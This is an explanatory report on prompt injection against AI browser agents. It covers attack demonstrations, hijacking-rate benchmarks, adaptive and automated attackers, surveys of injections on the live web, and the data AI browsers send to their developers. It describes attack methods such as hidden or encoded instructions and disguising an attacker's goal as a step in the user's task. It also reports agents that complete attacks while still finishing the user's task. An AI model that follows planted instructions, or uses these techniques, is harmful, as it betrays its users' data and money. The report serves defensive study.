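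The damage an attack can do depends more on what the agent can reach than on where it runs. Comet and Atlas were both standalone browsers, but Comet could open pages served by other programs on the user's computer, and Zenity used this to take control of the whole machine. OpenAI had blocked Atlas from those pages, and the attacks Zenity demonstrated on it reached only the user's online accounts. Google had also tried to block those pages in Gemini, but Zenity got past the block and again took over the computer.

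Former Atlas users who switch to OpenAI's Chrome extension are not clearly safer. Neither Weizman nor Zenity attacked the extension, so their results are no evidence either way about the security of its software. But it can use the logged-in sessions in a person's everyday browser, which the attackers in most of these demonstrations wanted. OpenAI's cloud browser is safer in this respect because it starts with none of those sessions.

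## Controlled tests of how often agents are hijacked

The demonstrations on Comet, Atlas and Claude's extension showed that attacks could work, but most did not include a success rate. Researchers estimate how often an agent is hijacked by running it on many prepared pages and counting the successful attacks. Published rates range from zero to more than 90%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers build and score their tests, so a rate alone is of little use to someone choosing a product.

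### How a test works

Researchers give an agent an ordinary user task, such as planning a trip or posting on a forum, on a website they control. They plant hostile content on a page the agent will read and choose a goal for the imaginary attacker, such as getting the agent to submit a credit card number. The agent receives only the user's task. The researchers then record whether it did what the attacker wanted and, in many tests, whether it also finished the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent achieved the attacker's goal.

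Tests need to score attack success and task completion separately because an agent can follow the attacker's instructions, complete the user's task, do both or do neither. Doing both is especially dangerous because the user sees finished work and has no reason to suspect an attack. Doing neither is hard to interpret. An agent that failed to carry out the attack only because it could not operate a form would still be classed as safe in a simple count of successful attacks.

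Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, dealt with this problem by pairing every attack with a harmless version of the same interaction. If an attack is designed to make the agent download a file, for example, the harmless version is an open request for the download. An agent that fails to carry out the attack but completes the harmless version counts as having defended itself. If it fails at both, the researchers attribute the result to lack of ability and exclude it. The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the total number of successful attacks and successful defences.

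Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks: 20 succeed, the agent resists 40, and it lacks the ability to carry out the other 40. A simple count gives an attack success rate of 20%. The corrected rate excludes the 40 attacks the agent couldn't carry out, which gives 20 out of 60, or 33%. The correction can only raise the rate, because it removes only failed attacks. It may raise the rate too much if an agent that resisted an attack then fails the harmless version for an unrelated reason.

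### Independent tests

*WebTrap Park* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) presents 1,226 tasks. The test pages record what the agent clicks and types, so the results do not depend on the agent's own report of what it did. The tasks cover prompt injection, deceptive page design (such as false warnings that the user must act urgently) and harmful requests from the user. The harmful requests test whether an agent will help a malicious user, which is a different problem from hijacking.

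*WebTrap Park* tested 15 combinations of a harness and a model. Prompt injection success rates ranged from 21% against Agent-E with OpenAI's GPT-4o to 55% against Skyvern with OpenAI's o3. Both harnesses are open source. The paper did not correct for lack of ability, so a less capable agent could appear more secure than it was.

*Harness Matters*, published by the same group in November, added that correction. It tested six versions of open-source harnesses, each with seven models, on 505 attack tasks, for 21,210 combinations. It also tested two commercial tools for building agents, Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use, with one model each. Overall, 32.55% of attacks on the open-source harnesses succeeded, but this figure includes 160 tasks with a malicious user, which the table leaves out.

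| System | Prompt injection | Deceptive page design |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4% | 54.4% |
| Browser Use, working from screenshots | 40.6% | 36.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8% | 42.8% |
| Browser Use, working from text | 35.4% | 37.1% |
| Agent-E | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3% | 25.5% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The commercial tools resisted prompt injection better than most of the open-source harnesses, even though they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which are among their developers' smaller models. Roughly one injection in six or seven still succeeded against them. Neither tool is a finished AI browser, and the two studies did not include Atlas or Comet.

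Wu and colleagues also ran tasks with no planted instructions or deceptive message, only an opportunity to do something unsafe. For example, a page for choosing a course had a field for a credit card number, and some agents filled it in although the task did not call for it. In the prompt injection tasks, SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these control cases and in 49.4% of the cases with a real attack. The planted text therefore seems to have added nothing to SeeAct's failure rate, so the 49.4% figure does not measure how often strangers' instructions hijacked it.

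A leaked card number harms the user equally whether the agent followed planted instructions or filled in every field it found. But developers need to know which problem their agent has, because better detection of planted instructions would not stop it from filling in every field.

### An attack that lets the user's task finish

*WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different team than *WebTrap Park*, studied attacks that present the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task. The agent pursues that goal and then returns to the user's task. The researchers tested the attacks mainly with one model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, a service for storing and sharing code.

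On long tasks, the agent achieved both the attacker's goal and the user's in 48% of runs, compared with 17% under the best older attack tested. Users who judge an agent's safety by whether it completed their task would miss all of these cases.

The study also shows that the attack's success rate depends heavily on whether success means diverting the agent at all or fully achieving the attacker's goal. On the long GitLab tasks, the attack diverted the agent at some point in 96% of runs, but the agent fully achieved the attacker's goal in 67%. The rate of full success was lower on short tasks, at 50%, perhaps because the agent read fewer pages and had less time to be diverted.

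These percentages are imprecise. They vary in steps of just over four points, which implies only 24 GitLab tasks of each length. The researchers also simplified the attacker's goals so that an agent would not appear safe merely because it was too incompetent to carry them out. The results are good evidence that an agent can work for both the user and an attacker in one session, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in a commercial browser.

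### How much the harness matters

AI companies may advertise a new model as more resistant to prompt injection, but people use that model through a harness. *Harness Matters* found that the choice of harness affected the success of prompt injection more than the choice of model did. Average attack success rates ranged from 8% to 49% across six harnesses and from 28% to 38% across seven models. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 36%, higher than the 28% for a much smaller open model from the Qwen family.

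A statistical analysis covering all the attack types found that the harness, the model and the particular combination of the two each affected the results. The probability of seeing such differences by chance was less than 1 in 10⁴⁵ for each. But with thousands of results, even a small effect can produce a tiny probability, so the ranges are a better guide to what matters in practice.

The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. Across all attack types, GPT-4o resisted attacks 84% of the time in Agent-E and 43% of the time in Skyvern 2.0. A more capable harness was not necessarily safer, because an agent that is better at operating web pages is also better at carrying out an attacker's instructions. Skyvern 2.0 could carry out 85% of the tasks, the most of any harness, but allowed five times as many successful prompt injections as Skyvern 1.0.

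Correcting for ability may also have changed how some harnesses compare. With GPT-4o, SeeAct avoided the unsafe action in 76% of cases in *WebTrap Park* and resisted the attack in 57% in *Harness Matters*. The *WebTrap Park* score may have included credit for tasks SeeAct couldn't do, although the tasks also changed between the studies.

As developers move from standalone browsers to extensions and chat applications, test results from the old products may not apply to the new ones, even if the model is identical. A developer that puts the same model into a new product usually changes what input the model receives, how it plans and which actions need approval.

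### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published several sets of attack success rates for browser use. When it began piloting Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported results from 123 test cases. Without mitigations, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded against an agent working on its own, according to Willison.

By November, Anthropic was using an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to be effective. It had 100 attempts in each test environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 1.4% with the improved safeguards that Anthropic had added to the extension. Anthropic still described prompt injection as far from solved.

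In July 2026, Anthropic published browser results in Claude Opus 5's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The figures below are for models without extra safeguards, tested with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

| Model, without safeguards | With extended thinking | Without extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
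| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Opus 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 considerably easier to hijack but had little effect on the two newer models, so longer reasoning does not reliably protect an agent. Claude Mythos 5, also a recent model, had a hijacking rate of 29.7% with extended thinking, so newer or more capable models are not always more resistant.

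The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards in place. This is the best result any developer has reported for a browser agent in the tests discussed here. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, up to 2.3% of those could still be vulnerable, at 95% confidence. But Anthropic chose the scenarios, and real attackers may think of others.

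Anthropic changed its tests over time, so its results cannot show a steady improvement across models. Without safeguards, the hijacking rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 but 31.5% for the later Opus 4.8. The newer model may have been more vulnerable, or the newer attacks may have been stronger. Telling these explanations apart requires comparing models on the same test, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

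Independent results can be much worse than a developer's own. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had a 36% success rate in *Harness Matters*, compared with 8.0% in Anthropic's test without safeguards. The studies used different harnesses, attacks and scoring rules, and the 36% probably includes some cases of carelessness like SeeAct's. But a company that puts Claude into its own browser cannot assume that attacks will succeed as rarely as they did in Anthropic's tests.

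A general test of prompt injection by the security firm Gray Swan ranked three Anthropic models differently from the browser test, in which Sonnet 5 was the strongest of the three and Mythos 5 was by far the weakest. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, Mythos 5 in 2.6% and Sonnet 5 in 5.9%, according to *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026). The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%.

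Results from programming tools are also a poor guide to browsers. In a programming environment, a single attempt by Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of cases, according to VentureBeat, a technology news site. That is less than a quarter of the model's 31.5% rate in the browser. Claude Code's perfect record in the test described earlier therefore offers only limited reassurance about Claude's browser extension.

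The July figures may not hold for any of the models Anthropic has released since. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

In December 2025, OpenAI described how it had used reinforcement learning to train a language model to find prompt injections that worked on Atlas. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. The method suits attacks on a browser agent because the attacker may learn only after many steps whether the injection made the agent send an email or transfer money.

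The attacker could test an injection before using it. It sent a candidate to a simulator, which predicted how the browser agent would respond and returned a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker used this record to revise the injection and could repeat the process several times before choosing a final version. The record is much more informative than a pass or fail result because it shows where the agent began to treat the injection as suspicious or stopped following it.

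The resignation letter described earlier came from this system. The agent never wrote the out-of-office reply the user had asked for, so this attack would have been easier to notice than those in *WebTrap*.

OpenAI reported that its attacker could make an agent carry out harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all Atlas users.

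OpenAI's attacker could read reasoning that the company does not show to users, an advantage over outsiders that OpenAI hoped would let it find attacks before criminals did. The company published no attack success rate from before or after the update, so its account is evidence of serious testing but not of how safe Atlas became. Zenity reported its attacks on Atlas the following month, which suggests that outsiders could still attack Atlas after the update, unless Zenity tested an earlier version.

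### What other developers disclosed

Most agent developers have published less than Anthropic or OpenAI. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* recorded what was publicly known about 30 widely used agents at the end of 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but the researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no account of how the company tested it. This matters because Comet worked with little supervision once given a task. The Index rated its autonomy among the highest of the 30 agents.

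Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Other developers could cite safety tests of the model inside their agent, but those are a poor substitute. *Harness Matters* found that GPT-4o's defence rate nearly halved from one harness to another.

Companies for which the Index lists no test results may still have tested their agents. Its researchers used public information and gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company may also keep results private to avoid helping attackers.

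### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

Many researchers test a defence with a fixed set of attacks from earlier work. This takes little effort and makes results easy to reproduce. But those attacks succeeded against older systems, and nobody wrote them to defeat the new defence. A developer can also adjust the defence until it blocks the whole set without making it better at blocking new wordings. A real attacker whose wording stopped working would try another.

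Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the 12 defences.

The team automated its attacks with a program that proposed some, scored the results and used the most promising to produce the next batch. It also held an online competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. In a direct comparison, people found a successful attack for every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

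One of the defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside content to keep the model on task. Another, Spotlighting, marks parts of the text to indicate which the model should trust. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful action as a step required by the user's request, much as in *WebTrap*, so repeating the request did not help.

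The 90% figure doesn't predict how often criminals will succeed. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, and left the question of how much effort that would take to later research. They gave their attackers ample computing power and, in some tests, access to the inside of the model. Some of the 12 defences were also meant to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its rules. Still, a criminal who can reuse one successful attack on thousands of people has good reason to spend a lot of time finding it.

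Developers now use adaptive attackers in their own tests, and the results depend heavily on the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Publishing only the single-attempt figure would mislead customers about what a persistent attacker could do.

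### The risk over many hostile pages

Most tests report the chance that one attack succeeds, but someone who uses an agent every day may meet many attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time the agent reads a hostile page, and the results are independent. The agent gets past *n* hostile pages safely with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

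If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an agent that encounters 100 independent attacks has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of being hijacked at least once. A low success rate on a single page can therefore become a high risk for a regular user.

| Success rate per hostile page | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
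| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The table also shows that a defence that cuts the attacks' success rate from 1% to 0.1% lets an agent visit ten times as many hostile pages at roughly the same overall risk.

However, repeated attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. An agent that ignores a planted review once will probably ignore it again. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, as Schneier reports. If attempts were independent, attackers should have succeeded within 15 attempts in about 38% of cases, but the actual figure was 20.0%. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt, attackers should have succeeded in 86% of cases after ten attempts, yet the rate was still below 79% after 200. Some cases seem easy for the attacker and others nearly impossible.

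Differences of this kind lower the number of people who suffer at least one successful attack. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time against half of all users and never against the other half, perhaps because their agents run in different harnesses. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 encounters about 43% of users will have suffered a successful attack, compared with 63% if everyone faced the same 1% rate. The share is lower because all the successful attacks fall on the vulnerable half, often hitting the same person more than once.

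Many users can also fall victim at once when results are dependent, because a wording that works may hijack every agent with the same weakness until the developer responds. The average number of successful attacks is therefore a useful figure for a developer. It is *n* × *p* whether or not the results are independent, as in the earlier example of 10,000 agents reading one planted review.

How often agents encounter attacks is even less certain than how often those attacks succeed. Researchers put an attack, or at least an opportunity for unsafe behaviour, into every security task, so their benchmarks don't measure how common hostile pages are. Suppose an agent reads 100 pages a day and 1% of attacks on it succeed. If one page in 10,000 is hostile, the agent will encounter three or four in a year, and the chance of at least one successful attack is about 4%, assuming independence. If one page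 in 100 is hostile, the chance is about 97%.

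## Prompt injection on the live web and recorded harm

Surveys of the public web suggest that easily recognised prompt injections appear on far fewer than one page in 10,000, and that few are meant to steal anything. Reports of attacks "in the wild" can still sound alarming because writers use the phrase loosely. An injection on a page is evidence that somebody made an attempt. Showing that an agent obeyed it requires further evidence, and showing that a person lost money or data requires more still.

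### A search of 1.2 billion pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, and found 27,860 matches. They grouped similar matches and inspected them by hand to remove tutorials, news articles and code samples that quoted an injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites) out of almost 25 million.

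To learn more about what the injections were meant to do, the researchers added results from Censys and Shodan, which find machines by scanning internet addresses. This brought the total to 15,387. The table shows the main aims, and some injections count under more than one.

| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense | 8,469 | 1,840 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
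| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Run harmful commands | 157 | 24 |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

Much of this prompt injection stems from a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs copy their pages. The most common injection was an instruction to produce a string of random numbers, which would spoil an automated copy of the page but do little harm to a person using a browser agent. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine were aimed at the AI system's hidden instructions and four at other secrets.

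Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl. Fewer than 2% were in comments and other user posts, which researchers used to attack Comet through Reddit and Atlas through X. But Common Crawl omits most social media, so this is weak evidence about how often such injections appear there.

About 45% of the injections in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are information that a server sends with a page and the browser does not display. An agent working from screenshots or the page's outline would not normally receive these injections.

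Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections directly ordered the model to abandon its task, but their search method shaped this result because they had searched for phrases of that kind. Attacks like those in *WebTrap*, which present the attacker's goal as a step in the user's own task, may contain no such phrase, so the researchers call their count a lower bound. They could also have missed injections in other languages, text inside images, and pages that a site shows only to AI agents.

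### Pranks, marketing and fraud

In a survey published in April 2026, Google searched several monthly editions of the same archive for common injection phrases. It had its Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and human reviewers checked the results. Most of the initial matches were educational. (Such mistakes are easy to make: a report on prompt injection by Palo Alto Networks opens with a notice telling AI agents not to follow the examples in it.)

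Google found many pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, while others wanted assistants to recommend their business. One site owner tried to trap AI visitors on a page that never finished loading. One of the more sophisticated examples was search marketing, apparently written by an automated tool.

A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude. Google saw little use of the data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025, and it thought most of the injections' authors were individuals running experiments or playing jokes. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could have been small, such as from 50 to 66.

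Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against web pages that carry prompt injections, took a more alarmed view in March. It wrote that attackers were "actively" weaponising the technique and described 12 cases from data its own systems had collected.

Its best example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses", with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some used invisible text, and others encoded the instruction or repeated it in several languages. The scammer was trying to make money and put in more effort than the pranksters had. But the target was an advertising platform's reviewer, not a shopper's agent, and Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed reviewer.

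Other cases were closer to the risks that users of browser agents face. One page contained instructions for agents to buy a pair of running shoes, another to make a donation, and two more to send $5,000 through PayPal. Attempts at unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the injections in the company's data, compared with 28.6% for nonsense output, 14.2% for destruction of data, and 9.5% for getting past content moderation.

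Palo Alto Networks had little visibility into which techniques succeeded, so it rated each injection by its author's intent. It therefore rated a hidden instruction telling an AI system to delete its database as "critical", however unlikely any system was to obey. Google considered a similar command to delete a user's files unlikely to work. The companies' wording makes them seem to disagree more than they do about what is on the web.

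The same caution applies to Sewani's claim, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, that an agent reading such a page executes the instructions as legitimate commands. Sewani's employer, the security company Forcepoint, found the ten examples on live websites, but that does not establish that any agent obeyed them.

### Why the counts differ

Much larger numbers come from the pages that browser agents visit. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on pages that a deployed agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. Several of the researchers work for Perplexity. Automatic filters marked about 1.09 million different pages as suspicious, and a panel of three AI models judged that 58,036 of them contained an instruction meant to divert the agent.

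| Source | Where the pages came from | How the researchers recognised injections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Common Crawl, October 2025 | Known phrases, then manual checks | 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion |
| Google | Common Crawl, several months | Known phrases, then Gemini and human review | 32% rise in malicious cases, no totals |
| Palo Alto Networks | Its own security data | Its own detection systems | 12 cases and percentages, no totals |
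| Chen and colleagues | Pages a browser agent had read | Automatic filters, then three AI models | 58,036 pages out of 1.09 million suspicious ones |

Chen and colleagues found six times as many affected pages as Khodayari and colleagues, but the studies used different methods, so the counts don't show that injections became six times as common. Chen and colleagues collected pages over a year rather than from a single edition of an archive, and their AI panel could recognise injections that used none of the usual phrases. The 58,036 pages are 5.3% of those the filters had already marked, and the agent read many pages that no filter marked.

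The aims of the injections also differ between the two sources, for similar reasons. Harmful commands made up about 1% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, while data destruction alone made up 14.2% in Palo Alto Networks' figures. A security company's systems look for dangerous pages, so its data probably contain a higher share of them than the web as a whole. A search for known phrases could easily miss an instruction to buy shoes, which need not tell the agent to ignore anything. Khodayari and colleagues also have no separate category for payments.

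### Whether agents obey what is already there

Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had found, with each page in four formats. They asked the models only to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Closed commercial models did so in 5 of 800 runs, while the smallest open models did so in 8% of their plain-text runs.

Plain text was the riskiest format overall, probably because it removes the clues that an instruction was hidden. The other formats sometimes only appeared safer because pages were too long for the model to process, so it produced no summary and could not follow the injection. In six runs, the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The models could not take actions, so these results do not measure what an agent would do with a payment form.

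Two fraud campaigns from the summer of 2026 relate more closely to that question. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) reports that one posed as the documentation for a programming library and targeted AI coding assistants. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, the attackers first raised their sites' search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them.

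Zscaler, the security company that discovered the campaigns, ran its own agent against the sites with several models. Such a test can show that an agent would obey the sites' instructions, but no customer's money was at stake.

### Confirmed losses

None of these surveys, company reports or news articles identifies a person who lost money or private data because a browser agent followed planted instructions. Such losses could have gone unreported, since surveys of web pages don't record what happened to visitors, and theft victims may never learn that an agent was involved.

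Some accounts do report real harm. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns that Zscaler found. But the entry is not good evidence of a loss, because an AI system wrote the summary, which gives neither a victim nor an amount, and Zscaler itself describes only what the sites were attempting.

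Demonstrations can also be mistaken for incidents. Iqbal writes that attacks on agents are "already manifesting in practice" and gives the theft of a login code through a Reddit comment as an example, but engineers at Brave carried out that attack as a demonstration. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* argues that AI browsers aren't worth the risk after Zenity's researchers took over a computer on stage. That worry about what could happen is reasonable, but the demonstration is not a recorded case of harm.

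Google suggests that few criminals have tried prompt injection, because it seemed exotic and difficult and a hijacked AI system often could not carry out the attack reliably. This is one possible reason for the lack of confirmed victims, and the crude injections on the public web fit it. However, Common Crawl would not contain attacks made through emails or calendar invitations.

Attackers may also have had too few targets. Browser agents still produce a small part of AI-driven traffic, and an attacker needs one that is signed in to something valuable. Someone who wants to steal passwords can instead send ordinary phishing emails to millions of people.

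Defences probably stopped some attacks, since the closed models rarely followed the injections in the summarising test, but they are unlikely to be the main reason. Zenity's attacks on Atlas and on Claude's extension remained possible for months after the developers heard of them, so a determined criminal could have used them.

Thefts may also have gone unnoticed or been blamed on something else. A hijacked agent acts in the user's own session, so a shop's records would show an order from the user's account, and a bank might treat the loss as ordinary card fraud. The user may suspect nothing if the agent also finished the task. Poor detection could easily hide scattered small thefts, but it is less likely to have hidden thousands of similar losses among users of the same agent, because somebody would probably have noticed the connection.

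The most convincing explanation is that there are few attackers and few targets, since criminals have little reason to learn a new technique for so few victims. A modest amount of theft could still have gone unreported.

### From prevalence to risk

The surveys give a rough estimate of how often an agent meets an attack, which the laboratory tests could not measure. At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found, an agent that read 100 randomly chosen pages a day would come across an injection every three or four years, and most of those would be harmless to its user. At most ten of their 1.2 billion pages contained an attempt to extract data, so the same agent would need more than 3,000 years to reach one.

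That figure is too reassuring. Agents don't choose pages at random, and the criminals in Zscaler's campaigns worked to put their sites where agents would look. The estimate also leaves out email, where an attacker can send an injection directly to a chosen victim. A survey of a single moment is also more likely to find long-lasting injections than brief ones. Khodayari and colleagues found copies of some affected pages from a year earlier, and 66% of those copies already contained an injection. A scam site that disappears after three days is unlikely to appear in a monthly archive.

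The low success rate of existing injections is also a poor forecast, because most attackers never adapted them to a particular agent. Chen and colleagues found that injections copied unchanged from real websites succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When an automated attacker revised them after each failure, the average success rate across the agents tested rose to 79%.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Trick Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Into Phishing Scam* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the security company Guardio used Comet's running commentary to improve a fake page until the agent accepted it. The process took less than four minutes.

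The number of attacks could also rise suddenly as agents become more common, because a fraud that loses money with few visits can become profitable with many, even if agents are no easier to fool. In a hypothetical example, a fake shop costs a criminal $500 to set up, one in 1,000 visiting agents falls for it, and each success brings in $200. With 1,000 agent visits, the criminal can expect to earn $200, a loss of $300 after the setup cost. With 10,000 visits, the expected earnings are $2,000, a profit of $1,500.

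## What AI browsers record and send to their developers

Developers of AI browsers receive users' data far more often than attackers do. An attacker gets data only if the agent reads a planted instruction and follows it. But most of these products run the model on a company's servers, so the browser has to send a page there before the model can answer questions about it. Users accept some of this data collection when they switch on a feature. The disputes are about how much the browser sends, how long the company keeps it, and whether the privacy settings work as described.

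### The path of a page

A patient might open a test result on a hospital's website and ask the browser's assistant to explain it. The browser sends the question to the developer's server with the page's text, its address or both, and often an identifier for the account or device. After the model answers, the developer may delete the page, keep it with the conversation, save a fact from it for later use, or train new models on it.

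An agent usually sends more than a sidebar does, because a task of 30 steps can produce 30 views of the user's accounts. Some of these will include information the task didn't require, such as the subject lines of other emails.

A web address alone can reveal a lot. Search engines normally put the user's search terms in the address of the results page, and a health website may put the name of an illness in a page's address. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* notes that some addresses contain passwords or account numbers. An internet provider can usually see which website a person visits over an encrypted connection, but not which page. The browser has the full address and can send it to its developer. If each address arrives with the same device identifier, the company can assemble a history of someone's interests and worries without receiving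 the text of any page.

### What the developers say they keep

When Atlas users switched on browser memories, OpenAI's servers summarised the pages they visited, using filters meant to leave out identity numbers, passwords, medical records and financial information. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas*, a help page on data controls, the company deleted the page contents straight after summarising them, and deleted the summaries within seven days. The seven-day limit did not apply to the memories made from those summaries. In one of OpenAI's examples, a memory recorded the user's plan for a trip to Big Sur in California and the websites they had consulted.

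OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people browsed unless they opted in. But it disclosed at launch that if users allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations, this included pages they had attached through the sidebar and memories that informed their chats. Training on conversations was on by default, according to The Washington Post's *ChatGPT just came out with its own web browser* (2025). OpenAI could therefore train on a page if a user who had never changed the settings asked ChatGPT about it in the sidebar.

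Other settings were easy to misunderstand. Deleting all chats left the browser memories in place. Incognito mode signed the user out of ChatGPT, but OpenAI still kept signed-out chats for 30 days to detect abuse. Atlas also sent diagnostic logs by default, and these could include publicly known web addresses. Agent mode had stricter limits, according to launch rules that Willison quoted: the agent could not read or write ChatGPT memories, and the pages it visited were not added to the browsing history.

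The products that replaced Atlas are part of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a general setting that lets users choose whether their conversations help train models. This setting also covers pages in the new products if OpenAI treats them as it treated pages attached to Atlas's sidebar. Users can instead start a temporary chat. OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ* says that these chats create no memories and that OpenAI does not use them to improve its models while they remain temporary.

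Perplexity's privacy notice of 23 October 2026 says the company records the browsing history of Comet users with synced accounts, depending on their settings. It also says Comet stores some browsing information on the user's device, where Perplexity does not access it. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* summarises both statements. They can both be true, but a user would have to know which information Perplexity records and which stays on the device.

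Google took a narrower approach to memory in Chrome. In October 2025, before Google added auto browse, The Washington Post reported that Chrome did not let Gemini store memories of what web pages contained, although Gemini could answer questions about the user's browsing history.

Browser Use, the open-source agent, can keep more data on the device because it lets people run the model on their own computer. Atlas had a more limited option on macOS 26, where users could have their computer summarise pages for browser memories without sending the contents to OpenAI for that purpose.

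| Product | What the company keeps | Default | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Summaries for up to seven days, and memories | Memories off until the user opts in | Block a site, or delete history or memories |
| ChatGPT | Conversations | Training on conversations on, as of October 2025 | Turn off training, or use a temporary chat |
| Comet | Browsing history for synced accounts, depending on settings | Access to history on | Switch off access to history, with disputed effect |
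| Gemini in Chrome | No memories of page contents, as of October 2025 | Gemini consults history when asked | The user decides whether to ask |
| Browser Use with a local model | No page data needs to reach a model company | The user selects the model | Keep the model on the device |

### Health information in Atlas's memories

Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tested Atlas in the week of its launch. She told The Washington Post that it had stored the name of a real doctor and a memory about registering for "sexual and reproductive health services via Planned Parenthood Direct".

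OpenAI responded that it had improved its systems and that Atlas was not meant to remember details of a user's medical care, according to Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* (2025). Cohen's test shows that the filters failed at least once on information many people would want excluded, but one person's test cannot show how often they failed. A filter that recognises a medical record may still miss a clinic's sign-up page, because the page contains no diagnosis. Checking whether OpenAI's changes worked would have required repeating the test on a later version.

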